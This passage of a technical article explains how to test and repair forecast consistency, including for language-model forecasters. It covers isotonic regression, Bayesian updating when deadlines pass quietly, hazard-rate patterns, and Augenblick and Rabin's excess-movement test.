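1. Find two neighbouring forecasts where the later one is lower.
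2. Replace both with their average.
3. If that average is out of order with a neighbour, add the neighbour to the group and replace all of its members with the average of their original values.
4. Repeat until the curve no longer falls anywhere.

The curve 10, 20, 90, 21, 95 falls only from 90 to 21. The average of those two forecasts is 55.5, which lies between 20 and 95, so the repaired curve is 10, 20, 55.5, 55.5, 95. The average is the right replacement because it is the single number with the smallest total squared distance from 90 and 21. In the curve 10, 40, 30, 20, 50, averaging 40 and 30 gives 35, which is still above the 20 that follows. The repair therefore replaces 40, 30 and 20 with their average, 30, giving 10, 30, 30, 30, 50.

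More reliable forecasts should get more weight in the average. Suppose the 90 is a single answer and the 21 is the average of ten equally noisy runs. The 21 then gets ten times the weight, and both forecasts become (90 + 10 × 21)/11, or about 27.

Isotonic regression always moves a falling curve closer to the outcomes, whenever the event happens and even if it never does. The outcomes form a non-falling curve of zeros and ones, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 if the event happens between the third and fourth deadlines. Non-falling curves form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also non-falling. Moving a point from outside a convex set to the nearest point inside, as isotonic regression does, brings it closer to every member of the set, including the outcomes. For the curve 10, 20, 90, 21, 95, the repair improves the Brier score, averaged over the five deadlines, by 0.186 if the event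 happens between the third and fourth deadlines and by 0.048 in every other case.

The guarantee covers the curve as a whole, so the repair can make an individual forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and is now 5 percentage points too high. The total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more.

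For small drops, the guaranteed gain is tiny: repairing 30% and 28% to 29% and 29% guarantees a reduction of only 0.0002 in the sum of the two squared errors. The guaranteed gain is greater for large drops, but the repaired numbers may be hard to believe. In the first example, the intended curve was 10, 20, 20.5, 21, 95 if the 90 was a slip for 20.5, or 10, 20, 90, 91, 95 if the 21 was a slip for 91. The repair changes the third and fourth values to 55.5, which is far from those values in either curve and leaves an implausible flat stretch between the two deadlines.

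### Does greater consistency make forecasts more accurate?

Among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation leaves open whether making a forecaster more consistent would also make it more accurate in general, beyond the small gain that isotonic regression guarantees.

Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it writes one or more related questions, gets a forecast for all of them, and adjusts the forecasts to the consistent values that would guarantee a bettor the largest profit. This method would change a falling pair of 90% and 21% to 61% for both, because it averages the logarithms of the odds. The system can repeat the process on its own output. Applying all ten of the paper's checks to a depth of four would have cost about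 $2,500 per question even with a cheap model, so the researchers tried only a few combinations, using GPT-4o-mini.

The system did improve on the checks it targeted. For example, after four rounds aimed at negation, failures on that check fell from 43% to 9%. The next table shows results on other checks, using questions built from news articles. The "evidence" check combines the chances of an event with and without some piece of news, as in the treaty example with the January draft.

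| Check targeted, after four rounds | Consequence pairs failed | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o-mini alone) | 10% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 3% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 2% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Evidence | 6% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The consequence column is the most relevant to deadlines, and it improved every time, although the system never targeted that check. However, the Brier score got worse in two of the four cases. When the system targeted both negation and paraphrase, the model had no failures on consequence pairs but the worst accuracy in the table. The researchers conclude that neither accuracy nor performance on other checks improves reliably. Where accuracy did improve, the cause may have been something other than consistency, because combining the answers to several paraphrases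 is similar to averaging repeated runs, and the evidence check makes the model consider other relevant questions.

Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they changed the prompt. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both versions, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule did not improve.

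Yuan and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. The model reads a group of about seven related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each, and produces a new forecast for every question. Its training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on past questions, consistency within each group, and closeness to the original forecasts. On questions published after the small model's release, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced order violations by 82.5%. The researchers say their method overcomes the apparent trade-off between consistency and accuracy.

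Their comparisons with other methods help to show where the gain in accuracy came from. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Without the consistency reward | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| With ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
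| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Average of ten runs, with no further model | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the rules, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the consistency reward left accuracy essentially unchanged, as did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same one. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but hardly affected the order violations. By contrast, when GPT-5.1 read the same material as the trained model, its accuracy improved but almost all of its order violations remained. The difference in accuracy between averaging ten runs and using the full method could be due to chance.

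The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Yuan and colleagues show that a forecaster can become more accurate and more consistent at the same time, but not that the added consistency caused the added accuracy. Their own comparisons suggest that the accuracy came from the reasoning and the repeated runs. This fits the ArbitrageForecaster result, where a system that worked only on the numbers became more consistent without becoming reliably more accurate.

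The nearest consistent forecasts in the table come from extending isotonic regression to other rules, such as the rule that probabilities must sum to 100%. Their gain of 2.8% was not guaranteed, because the guarantee applies to each group of questions as a whole, and the researchers scored only the original question in each group.

### Choosing a repair

For a small drop like the treaty's 8%, 30% and 28%, repeating the questions and averaging the answers is a sensible first step. It takes little effort, often removes the drop, and improves accuracy even when it doesn't. If a drop of a few points remains, isotonic regression can remove it. Applied to the treaty forecasts, it gives 8%, 29% and 29%, which is good enough for most purposes. A drop of 20 points or more justifies reading the forecaster's reasoning for both deadlines, because one answer may rest on a misread question or on evidence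 the forecaster overlooked in the other, and neither problem can be identified from the numbers alone.

Testers should keep the original forecasts alongside the repaired ones. A repaired curve always passes the deadline check, so the originals are needed to measure how consistent the forecaster was. They are also needed to track how the forecaster's beliefs changed. If the tester raises the December value on February's curve from 28% to 29% but didn't apply the same procedure to January's curve, part of the revision between the two months comes from the tester.

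## How a forecast should change when time passes without the event

If the two countries still haven't signed their treaty by the end of March, the forecaster should give a lower probability of a signature by the end of December than in January, even if no news about the talks has come out. The forecaster had given a signature by March a 10% chance, so three months without one are evidence against a signature by December. The January deadline curve determines how much the probability should fall.

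That curve was 10% by March, 25% by June and 40% by December. In 100 equally likely ways the year could go, the countries sign by the end of March in 10. If they haven't signed by then, only the other 90 remain possible. They sign later in the year in 30 of those 90, so the December forecast should fall from 40% to 30/90, or 33%.

In general, let F(X) be today's probability that the event happens by date X. Suppose that by an earlier date t, the only news is that the event has not happened. Then, by the definition of Bayesian updating,

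New forecast
= P(event after t but by X) / P(no event by t)
= (F(X) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The numerator is the difference between two points on the deadline curve, and the denominator is the chance that the event would not happen by t. For the June deadline, the formula gives (25 − 10)/90, or about 17%.

The forecast falls by F(t) × (1 − F(X)) / (1 − F(t)), which is never negative. It is zero only if the event had no chance of happening by t, or if the forecaster was certain that it would happen by X. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, mention Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl and stays sure however many he smashes without finding it. In *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting insider trading on prediction markets, the price of a deadline contract behaves in the same way. Without informative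 news, it never rises until the event happens, and then it jumps to 1.

The formula applies to questions that can resolve yes at any time up to a fixed deadline. If the event can happen only on a fixed day, as with an election, the fact that it hasn't happened before then is no evidence about whether it will. If the question asks whether something will *not* happen by a date, the forecast should rise as time passes without the event.

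### A hazard rate of 5% a month

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If it is 5% every month, the chance of twelve quiet months is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of the event within the year is 46%. The chance of the event within six months is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. After six quiet months, the forecast for the end of the year should therefore be

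(46.0% − 26.5%) / (1 − 0.265) = 26.5%.

The result matches the original six-month forecast because six months remain and each month still carries a 5% risk. The same reasoning works when the hazard rate varies. Lecture notes by Rodríguez derive the probability of no event by time t as exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x)dx), where λ is the hazard rate. Substituting this into the formula for the new forecast cancels the hazard before t and leaves 1 − exp(−∫ₜˣ λ(x)dx), which depends only on the risk between t and the deadline.

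The fall from 46% to 26.5% is consistent with the martingale property. At the start of the year, there is a 73.5% chance that the first six months will be quiet and a 26.5% chance that the event will happen, taking the forecast to 100%. The average is

0.735 × 26.5% + 0.265 × 100% = 19.5% + 26.5% = 46%.

*Decay Functions*, a blog post about building a forecasting bot, uses a simpler rule for events with a constant hazard. When a quarter of the time has passed, the probability falls by roughly a quarter of its original value. Halfway through the year, this rule would reduce 46% to 23%, which is close to the right answer, but it would reduce 90% to 45%, when the right answer is 68%. The rule subtracts the probability assigned to the time that has passed but doesn't divide by the probability that the event would not have happened by then. This omission matters most when the event was likely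 to have happened already.

### Early and late risk

Some events can realistically happen only near the deadline. *Decay Functions* gives the example of negotiations over the US debt ceiling, the legal limit on government borrowing, where each side gains by holding out. It suggests that 10% of the total probability of a deal might lie in the first eleven months, 35% in the two weeks before the final day, and 55% on the final day. If the forecast for a deal starts at 46%, it should still be 43% after eleven months without a deal and 32% just before the final day.

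A ceasefire is the opposite case, because it is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks. In the post's example, a 40% chance of collapse within a year falls to 10% or lower after six peaceful months. It falls to 10% if about five sixths of the original probability was in the first half of the year. The next table applies the three patterns to the same starting forecast. In the early and late patterns, the probability is spread evenly within each stretch.

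| Pattern | At the start | After six quiet months | After eleven quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early risk (ceasefire collapse) | 46.0% | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Constant hazard | 46.0% | 26.5% | 5.0% |
| Late risk (budget deal) | 46.0% | 44.6% | 43.4% |

A forecaster who has given a full deadline curve doesn't need to choose a pattern, because the curve shows when the risk comes. In Polymarket prices, a US strike on Iran had a 20% chance by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December. Fan and colleagues divide the 20% by the 75% to get a 27% chance that a strike would come in the first week if it came by 31 December. The same division gives 84% for 31 March, so traders thought most of the risk came before April. If March had ended without a strike or any other news, the December price should have fallen to (0.75 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or 32%. A constant hazard starting from the same 75%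 would have left it at 70%.

When there is only one forecast for one deadline, the forecaster has to infer the pattern of risk over time from knowledge of the event. *Decay Functions* suggests late risk for negotiations, early risk where survival is a sign of stability, and a constant hazard when there is no clear reason to expect either. It helps to ask whether anyone who could bring about the event would gain by waiting. The post also mentions risk that peaks in the middle, as when a military exercise could turn into an attack. The forecast should fall sharply once the exercise ends. The post's bot leaves this pattern out because a language model could too easily overreact to such dates.

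Past cases can help too, if the tester includes those where nothing happened. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) estimates hazard rates from contracts that resolved yes, by dividing 1 by the average time to the event. This leaves out the cases where the event didn't happen, so it can greatly overstate the risk for a new question. If the true chance is 5% a month and the deadline is one year away, the events that happen before the deadline take about 5.4 months on average, so this method would put the chance at 17% a month and 89% over the year. The tester can get the right figure by dividing the number of events by the total time that all the questions were open, including those that resolved no.

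The paper also shows that a broad category of events can include different timing patterns. A constant hazard fitted its 18 contracts on fast-moving geopolitical events acceptably, though 18 cases are too few to rule out many alternatives. Regulatory decisions had two typical waiting times, and a constant hazard matched neither, so the paper proposes separating announcements from formal decisions.

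Uncertainty about the hazard rate shifts risk towards the start of the period. *Hazard and Survival*, a statistics tutorial, explains this with patients whose disease may progress quickly or slowly. The longer a patient goes without progression, the more likely it is that they belong to the slow group. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event's monthly hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. After six months without the event, the chance that the hazard is 2% has risen from 50% to 59%, and the average hazard has fallen from 5% to 4.4%. The formula accounts for this automatically if the original curve included the uncertainty.

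### Forecasters who never lower the number

A forecast should stay constant as time passes without the event only if the event couldn't have happened during that time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 46% chance that an event will happen within twelve months, based on a hazard of 5% a month, and would still say 46% after six months without it. The chance of getting through those six months without the event is 0.735, and if the event does happen her forecast goes to 100%. Her average forecast after six months will therefore be 0.735 × 46% + 0.265 × 100%, or about 60%. She should expect to move up by 14 points, which breaks the martingale property. To justify 46% with six months left, the hazard would have to be almost 10% a month, and with one month left it would have to be 46%.

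This mistake is common. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students problems about waiting for a bus or searching a desk's drawers for a letter. In the bus problem, there is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one is equally likely to arrive in any of the next six five-minute intervals. No student got all the numbers right in either problem. Each student answered two forms, and the answers on 43 of the 122 forms assumed that the overall chance of success stayed constant. One student explained, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" The researchers suggest that such students saw the probability as a fixed property of the desk, so an empty drawer couldn't change it.

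On another 38 forms, the students instead kept the chance for each interval or drawer constant. For the bus, this means subtracting 10 points for every five minutes that pass without one, which leaves out the same division as the bot's rule does.

| Waiting time without a bus | Correct chance that it still comes | Subtracting 10 points each time | Correct chance in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
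| None | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 56% (5/9) | 50% | 11% (1/9) |
| 15 minutes | 43% (3/7) | 30% | 14% (1/7) |
| 25 minutes | 20% (1/5) | 10% | 20% (1/5) |

The last column may explain why people are reluctant to lower their forecasts. As the wait goes on, the bus becomes more likely to come in the next five minutes, even though it becomes less likely to come at all that evening. Someone who feels that the bus is increasingly "due" is right only about the next five minutes.

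Falk and colleagues made the desk problem easier by giving the desk ten drawers, two of them locked, and asking for the chance that the letter was in an unlocked one. The locked drawers represent the possibility that the search will fail, and they still count as the searcher opens the others. A third of a new group of 54 students solved this version, but none of them then solved the bus problem. For the treaty, the locked drawers correspond to the 60 cases out of 100 in which the countries don't sign by December. Those 60 remain possible all year, while quiet months rule out some of the other 40.

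### Checking a quiet month

The formula lets a tester compare a forecaster's revisions with her own earlier curve:

1. Record the deadline curve today, including a deadline on the next day of asking.
2. On that day, if the event has not happened, use the formula to compute the forecast implied for each later deadline.
3. Subtract the implied forecast from the one the forecaster now gives.

The treaty forecaster's January curve has no deadline at the end of January. If the 10% chance by March is spread evenly over the three months, it gives about 3% for January, which leads to these results:

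| Deadline | Forecast on 1 January | Implied for 1 February | Given on 1 February | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10% | 7% | 8% | +1 point |
| June | 25% | 22% | 30% (out of order) | +8 points |
| December | 40% | 38% | 28% | −10 points |

The February answers for June and December break date monotonicity, so at least one of them is wrong and the gap calculated from it is unreliable. Even if the December answer is what the forecaster meant, a quiet January explains only 2 points of its 12-point fall. But a gap in one case doesn't prove the forecaster was inconsistent, because other news also arrives. If the negotiators met in January and failed to publish a draft, that could account for the other 10 points. Measurement noise also contributes to the gap. If each answer has a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap has a standard deviation of about 3 points because it combines three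 answers.

Under the forecaster's own curve, the gaps between the actual and implied forecasts should average zero over many questions, because news that pushes forecasts above the implied value should balance news that pushes them below it. This holds even if the tester looks only at questions where the event had not happened by the second day, because the implied forecast already accounts for the time that passed without it. The sample must include all of these questions, however they resolved later.

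The tester can also check the forecaster's reasoning without waiting by asking on 1 January, "If the treaty is unsigned at the end of June, what is the chance that the countries will sign it by December?" The curve implies (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%, so an answer of 40% would contradict the curve. As with the question about the draft, the tester still needs the later comparison to see whether she acts on her answer.

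### False drift

A forecast that an event will happen by a deadline can fall every day and still be correct each time. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about the forecasting site Metaculus, starts from a complaint by the blogger Scott Alexander that one forecast had gone down almost every day. He argued that investors who saw a share do that would bet against it and stop the decline. A commenter replied with the example of a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero starts at about 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls every day, reaching 41% after five days, 10% after nine and 0% after ten. The forecast falls every day only because this sequence excludes the cases where a zero appeared.

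The arithmetic is the same for an event with a hazard of 5% a month. In the first month, the forecast for the year has a 95% chance of falling by 2.84 points and a 5% chance of rising by 54 points. On average, there are 19 falls for every rise, and together they cancel it out (19 × 2.84 ≈ 54), so betting on a fall would win 19 times out of 20 but make no money on average.

The balance disappears if the sample leaves out the rises. Among questions that start at 46%, those still open after six quiet months have fallen by 19.5 points, and those that resolve no eventually fall by all 46. We can't judge the forecaster from either fall. Selecting only questions that resolved yes creates an upward drift instead. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) selects questions this way. It compares Polymarket prices just before an event with the decline that the hazard rate implies, and treats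 any extra rise as a possible sign of insider trading. Some extra rise is likely even without insiders, because public news often comes before an event.

A tester can also leave out the rises by accident. Downloading only the questions that are open today omits those that resolved yes early. Some records stop at the last forecast before the event, so the tester has to add the jump to 100%. A small sample may also contain no events, which economists call the peso problem, after the market for Mexican pesos, where they first noticed it. If 20 independent questions each have a 5% monthly hazard, there is a 36% chance that a month will pass without any of the events, and all 20 forecasts should then fall. With 100 questions, the chance is 0.6%.

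Augenblick and Rabin show that a single history in which the event never happens can badly mislead a statistical test. In their example, a politician wins an election if he avoids a gaffe until polling day, and at the start he has a 50% chance of doing so. If he does avoid one, the forecast probability of his victory rises slightly every day. With enough days, a standard test on this one history will reject Bayesian updating with almost complete confidence, even though every forecast was correct. To avoid this, they use the test only when the data contain a minimum amount of movement.

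A steady decline can still reflect a real fault in the forecast. Alexander suggested that Metaculus might be averaging new forecasts with old ones that people hadn't updated, so that the published figure was slow to reflect bad news. An average like that falls quickly at first and then levels off. With a constant hazard, the falls get larger as the deadline approaches, in the die example from 4 points on the first day to 10 on the last. But a sound forecast also levels off if most of the risk comes early, so the tester needs the original deadline curve to tell a slow forecaster from one who expected the danger to pass.

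## Testing whether forecasts move too much

A tester can also judge a forecast history by the size of its revisions. A Bayesian revises her forecast only because she has learned something, so large revisions should, on average, leave her more certain. Suppose a forecaster goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. She has made three large revisions but ends up slightly less certain than when she started. Augenblick and Rabin published a test for this pattern in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021. The test requires only the forecasts, so the tester doesn't need to know what news prompted the revisions or how the forecaster should have interpreted it.

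Movement is the sum of the squared revisions in a forecast's history. A forecast that rises by 3 percentage points and then falls back has movement of 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018. A single 12-point revision has movement of 0.0144. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start of a period minus the uncertainty at its end, so it is negative when the forecaster becomes less sure. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction.

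Under Bayesian updating, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This holds over any period and for any kind of news, as long as the forecaster's probabilities for the news are right.

### Why the two are equal on average

The proof starts with a single revision, from p to the next forecast p′:

One-step excess movement
= (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]
= p′² − 2pp′ + p² − p + p² + p′ − p′²
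= 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′
= (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The first factor depends only on the present forecast, so it is fixed when the news arrives. The second factor averages zero by the martingale property, so the product does too. For a longer history, the tester adds up the steps. The uncertainties in the middle cancel, leaving the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty.

In the treaty example, a forecaster at 40% moves to 76% if the negotiators publish a draft and to 28% if they don't. The excess movement is (−0.2)(−0.36) = 0.072 in the first case and (−0.2)(0.12) = −0.024 in the second. The second value is negative because the fall from 40% to 28% reduces uncertainty by more than the square of the change. With a 25% chance of a draft, the average excess movement is 0.018 − 0.018 = 0.

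Once a question resolves, no uncertainty remains. The expected movement over a whole resolved history therefore equals the uncertainty of the first forecast. The forecast of two heads in two coin tosses shows how this works:

| Tosses | Forecast history | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
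| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. No history has exactly that movement. The theorem fixes only the average, and the spread of individual values around it can vary greatly with the kind of news.

Augenblick and Rabin found the equality for resolved histories in a footnote to a 1977 paper by the mathematicians Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, but they know of no one who used it before them to test whether people update rationally.

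### A history worked by hand

The history that opened this section has three revisions:

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% to 54% | 0.0361 | −0.0209 | 0.0570 |
| 54% to 78% | 0.0576 | 0.0768 | −0.0192 |
| 78% to 44% | 0.1156 | −0.0748 | 0.1904 |
| Total | 0.2093 | −0.0189 | 0.2282 |

The formula gives the last column. For the third revision, the excess movement is (2 × 0.78 − 1)(0.78 − 0.44) = 0.56 × 0.34 = 0.1904. Most of the excess comes from this revision, in which the forecaster dropped from a fairly confident 78% to 44%. The rise from 54% to 78% has negative excess movement because it made her more certain.

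Her excess movement of 0.228 is only weak evidence that her forecasts move too much, even though it is about as large as the starting uncertainty of 0.2275. If the event then happens, the final jump to 100% brings her total movement to 0.523, more than twice the expected 0.2275. But because movement can't be negative, an average of 0.2275 still allows totals of 0.523 or more up to 43% of the time.

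### Why the revisions are squared

Adding up the absolute sizes of the revisions, so that 19, 24 and 34 points make 77, is less useful as a test because a sound forecaster has no fixed expected total on that measure. Suppose a forecast starts at 50%, and each piece of news is equally likely to move it up or down by the same number of points, until it reaches 0% or 100%.

| Size of each revision | Average number of revisions | Average total of absolute changes | Average movement |
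|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 points | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 25 | 0.25 |

All three forecasters are Bayesian. As the news comes in smaller pieces, the absolute total grows without limit, while the average movement stays at 0.25. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012) proves that, for a yes-or-no question with k revisions, the average absolute total is at most √k/2. That limit is 5 for 100 revisions and 50 for 10,000, though a sound forecaster's total may be far below it.

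Squaring works because (p′ − p)² = p′² − p² − 2p(p′ − p), and the last term averages zero. The expected squared revision therefore equals the expected rise in p². Uncertainty is p − p², and the average of p doesn't change, so the expected rise in p² equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Some other measures also have this property, such as Shannon entropy for uncertainty paired with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, for movement. One-step excess movement then becomes (p − p′) multiplied by the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). This version gives more weight to revisions of very confident forecasts, and it can't be used if a forecaster says 0% or 100% and later changes her mind, because the movement is then infinite. Augenblick and Rabin chose squares mainly because the formulas are simple and familiar, and don't claim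 that squares are statistically best.

### What too much movement means

The formula (2p − 1)(p − p′) is positive when a forecast moves towards or past 50% from either side. Excess movement therefore measures a tendency to return towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. A Bayesian's forecast of 80% will sometimes fall too, but on average its rises offset its falls.

Several familiar errors produce this tendency or its opposite. Suppose a forecaster at 20% receives a report that is right 80% of the time. The probability that the report is favourable is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The forecasts in the next table come from an example by Augenblick and Rabin, and the averages follow from them.

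| Forecaster | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 6% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1.00 |
| Counts the report twice (overreaction) | 80% | 2% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.40 |
| Counts the report by half (underreaction) | 33% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.51 |
| Counts her earlier forecast by half (base-rate neglect) | 67% | 11% | 0.075 | 0.022 | 3.45 |
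| Counts her earlier forecast twice (confirmation bias) | 20% | 2% | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.24 |

"Twice" and "by half" refer to the logarithm of the odds. Counting the report twice means treating it as two independent reports that agree.

The overreacting forecaster becomes more certain than a Bayesian, but her movement increases by even more. The forecaster who neglects the base rate moves more than a Bayesian and learns less. The ratio can't distinguish these errors or measure their severity. In a simulation with 20 reports, Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.27 for a forecaster who gave each report 25% too much weight, but 2.44 for one who gave her earlier forecast 25% too little. The second forecaster loses some of her accumulated evidence at every step, so her forecasts keep swinging.

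### Testing many histories

The expected value of each one-step excess is zero, whatever the question or starting forecast. The tester can therefore pool revisions from questions about elections, wars and treaties, and check whether the average excess is too far from zero.

1. Decide in advance which questions, forecasters and recording days to include, and keep every question however it resolves.
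2. If a question has resolved by the last recording day, add 0% or 100% as its final forecast.
3. For each revision, compute movement m, uncertainty reduction r and excess movement m − r.
4. Average the excess movement over all n revisions, and compute its standard deviation s.
5. Compute Z = √n × (average excess movement)/s. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 rejects Bayesian updating at the 95% confidence level.
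6. Compute the normalized excess movement, which is average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction.

Suppose 2,500 revisions have average movement of 0.012, average uncertainty reduction of 0.010 and a standard deviation of excess movement of 0.05. The average excess is 0.002, and its standard error is 0.05/√2,500 = 0.001, so Z is 2.0. The normalized figure is 1.2, meaning that movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 20%. With 625 revisions and the same averages, Z would be 1.0. Detecting an error of this size can therefore take thousands of revisions.

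Z measures the strength of the evidence and the normalized figure measures the size of the effect, so Augenblick and Rabin recommend reporting both along with the raw average. A raw excess of 0.01 is a 4% error if the average uncertainty reduction is 0.25, but a 100% error if the average reduction is 0.01. The tester should divide the two averages rather than average the ratios of individual histories. The history worked by hand, for example, has a ratio of 0.2093/(−0.0189), or about −11, which has no useful meaning.

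A day without a revision adds zero to both movement and uncertainty reduction. Including such days lowers the raw average but leaves the normalized figure unchanged and hardly affects Z. The theorem holds for any recording interval, so a tester can pool daily and monthly histories. If forecasters choose when to update, the equality still holds over each whole history, provided the tester adds the resolution at the end.

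The simple formula for Z assumes that the excess movements are uncorrelated. This holds for one Bayesian answering one question, even though her revisions aren't independent. But when ten forecasters follow the same question, a single news report can change all their forecasts. If the 2,500 revisions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between the excess movements within each group, the variance of the average would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and Z would fall from 2.0 to 0.85.

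The remedy is to cluster the standard errors, to allow for correlation within groups of revisions. Forecasters share news about an event, and each forecaster brings her own habits to every event, so Augenblick and Rabin cluster by both event and forecaster. The usual calculation adds the variance from clustering by forecaster to the variance from clustering by event, then subtracts the variance from clustering by each forecaster's history for each event, which the sum has counted twice. When each event has only one history, a simpler method is to resample whole events at random, recompute the average each time, and use the spread of those averages as the standard error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) resampled events 10,000 times in this way in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

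Errors can also cancel out in a pooled average. For example, forecasters might move too much when a question is new and too little when the deadline is near. To detect this, Augenblick and colleagues divide each event into time windows and fit a line that predicts each window's average movement from its average uncertainty reduction. Under Bayesian updating, the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of 1. Too much movement in windows with little news raises the intercept, and too little movement in windows with a lot of news flattens the slope. The researchers average the revisions in each window first because individual values are so noisy that they would flatten the slope even for a Bayesian. The tester has to define the windows by something known in advance, such as the time left, not by how much the forecasts moved.

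### Why the test needs enough movement

Z is reliable only when the sample is large enough for its average to follow a normal distribution approximately. Counting revisions is a poor way to check this, as Augenblick and Rabin show with the politician who loses an election if he makes any gaffe before polling day. In the short version of their example, three weeks remain and he has a 50% chance of a gaffe each week. (Their 2019 draft labels the weekly chance as 1/4, but the numbers fit 1/2. At 1/4, the first forecast of his victory would be 42%, and not 1/8.)

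| First gaffe | Probability | Forecasts of victory | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1/2 | 1/8, 0 | 1/64 | −6/64 |
| Week 2 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/4, 0 | 5/64 | −2/64 |
| Week 3 | 1/8 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 21/64 | +14/64 |
| None | 1/8 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 21/64 | +14/64 |

The probability-weighted average of the movements is 7/64, which equals the uncertainty of the first forecast, so the average excess movement is zero. This result depends on observing the different outcomes roughly in proportion to their probabilities.

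A long campaign without a gaffe produces the false rejection described earlier. If the campaign lasts 100 days and the forecast starts at 50%, the forecast rises by between 0.3 and 0.7 points each day. Total movement is 0.0026, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. Excess movement is negative on every day after the first and varies little, so Z is about −13. Half of all campaigns that start at 50% would produce this result.

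The test goes wrong because it underestimates the standard deviation when there has been no gaffe. The history then contains small daily gains but none of the large falls that would balance them, so the average revision looks far more precise than it is. A longer campaign without a gaffe makes this worse by adding more small revisions.

Augenblick and Rabin therefore use Z only when total movement across all the histories is at least 3. Each of these campaigns has an expected movement of 0.25, so a sample needs about 12 campaigns to reach 3. Around half of the politicians will have lost, and their histories contain the large falls that were missing. If all 12 happened to win, a one in 4,096 chance, total movement would be about 0.03 and the tester would not use Z.

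The threshold of 3 is a rule of thumb that the researchers chose by simulation. They created more than 300,000 mixtures of revisions that Bayesian updating could produce, drew 1,000 samples from each, and applied a test that should wrongly reject 5% of the time. The rate of wrong rejections stayed below 10% for 73% of the mixtures when they required total movement of at least 0.5, for 90% when they required at least 1, and for 97% when they required at least 3. A few extreme mixtures still caused frequent errors with total movement above 5, so meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that Z is reliable.

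For resolved questions, the tester can apply the rule before collecting any revisions by requiring the uncertainties of the first forecasts to add up to at least 3. This takes 12 questions that start at 50%, or 64 that start at 5%. The sample of 2,500 revisions has total movement of 2,500 × 0.012 = 30, well above the minimum. The history worked by hand has total movement of 0.209, so the tester should not compute Z for it.

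### How much movement one history can have

A single history can still show too much movement if its total is extreme. For a resolved history that starts at 50%, expected movement under Bayesian updating is 0.25. If movement exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would raise the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A tester who sees movement above 5 can therefore reject Bayesian updating at the 95% confidence level. For any first forecast p, Markov's inequality gives a limit of p(1 − p)/0.05.

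Augenblick and Rabin lower the limit by also bounding the variance of movement. Let u be the uncertainty of the first forecast, M the total movement and dₜ the revision at step t. Then

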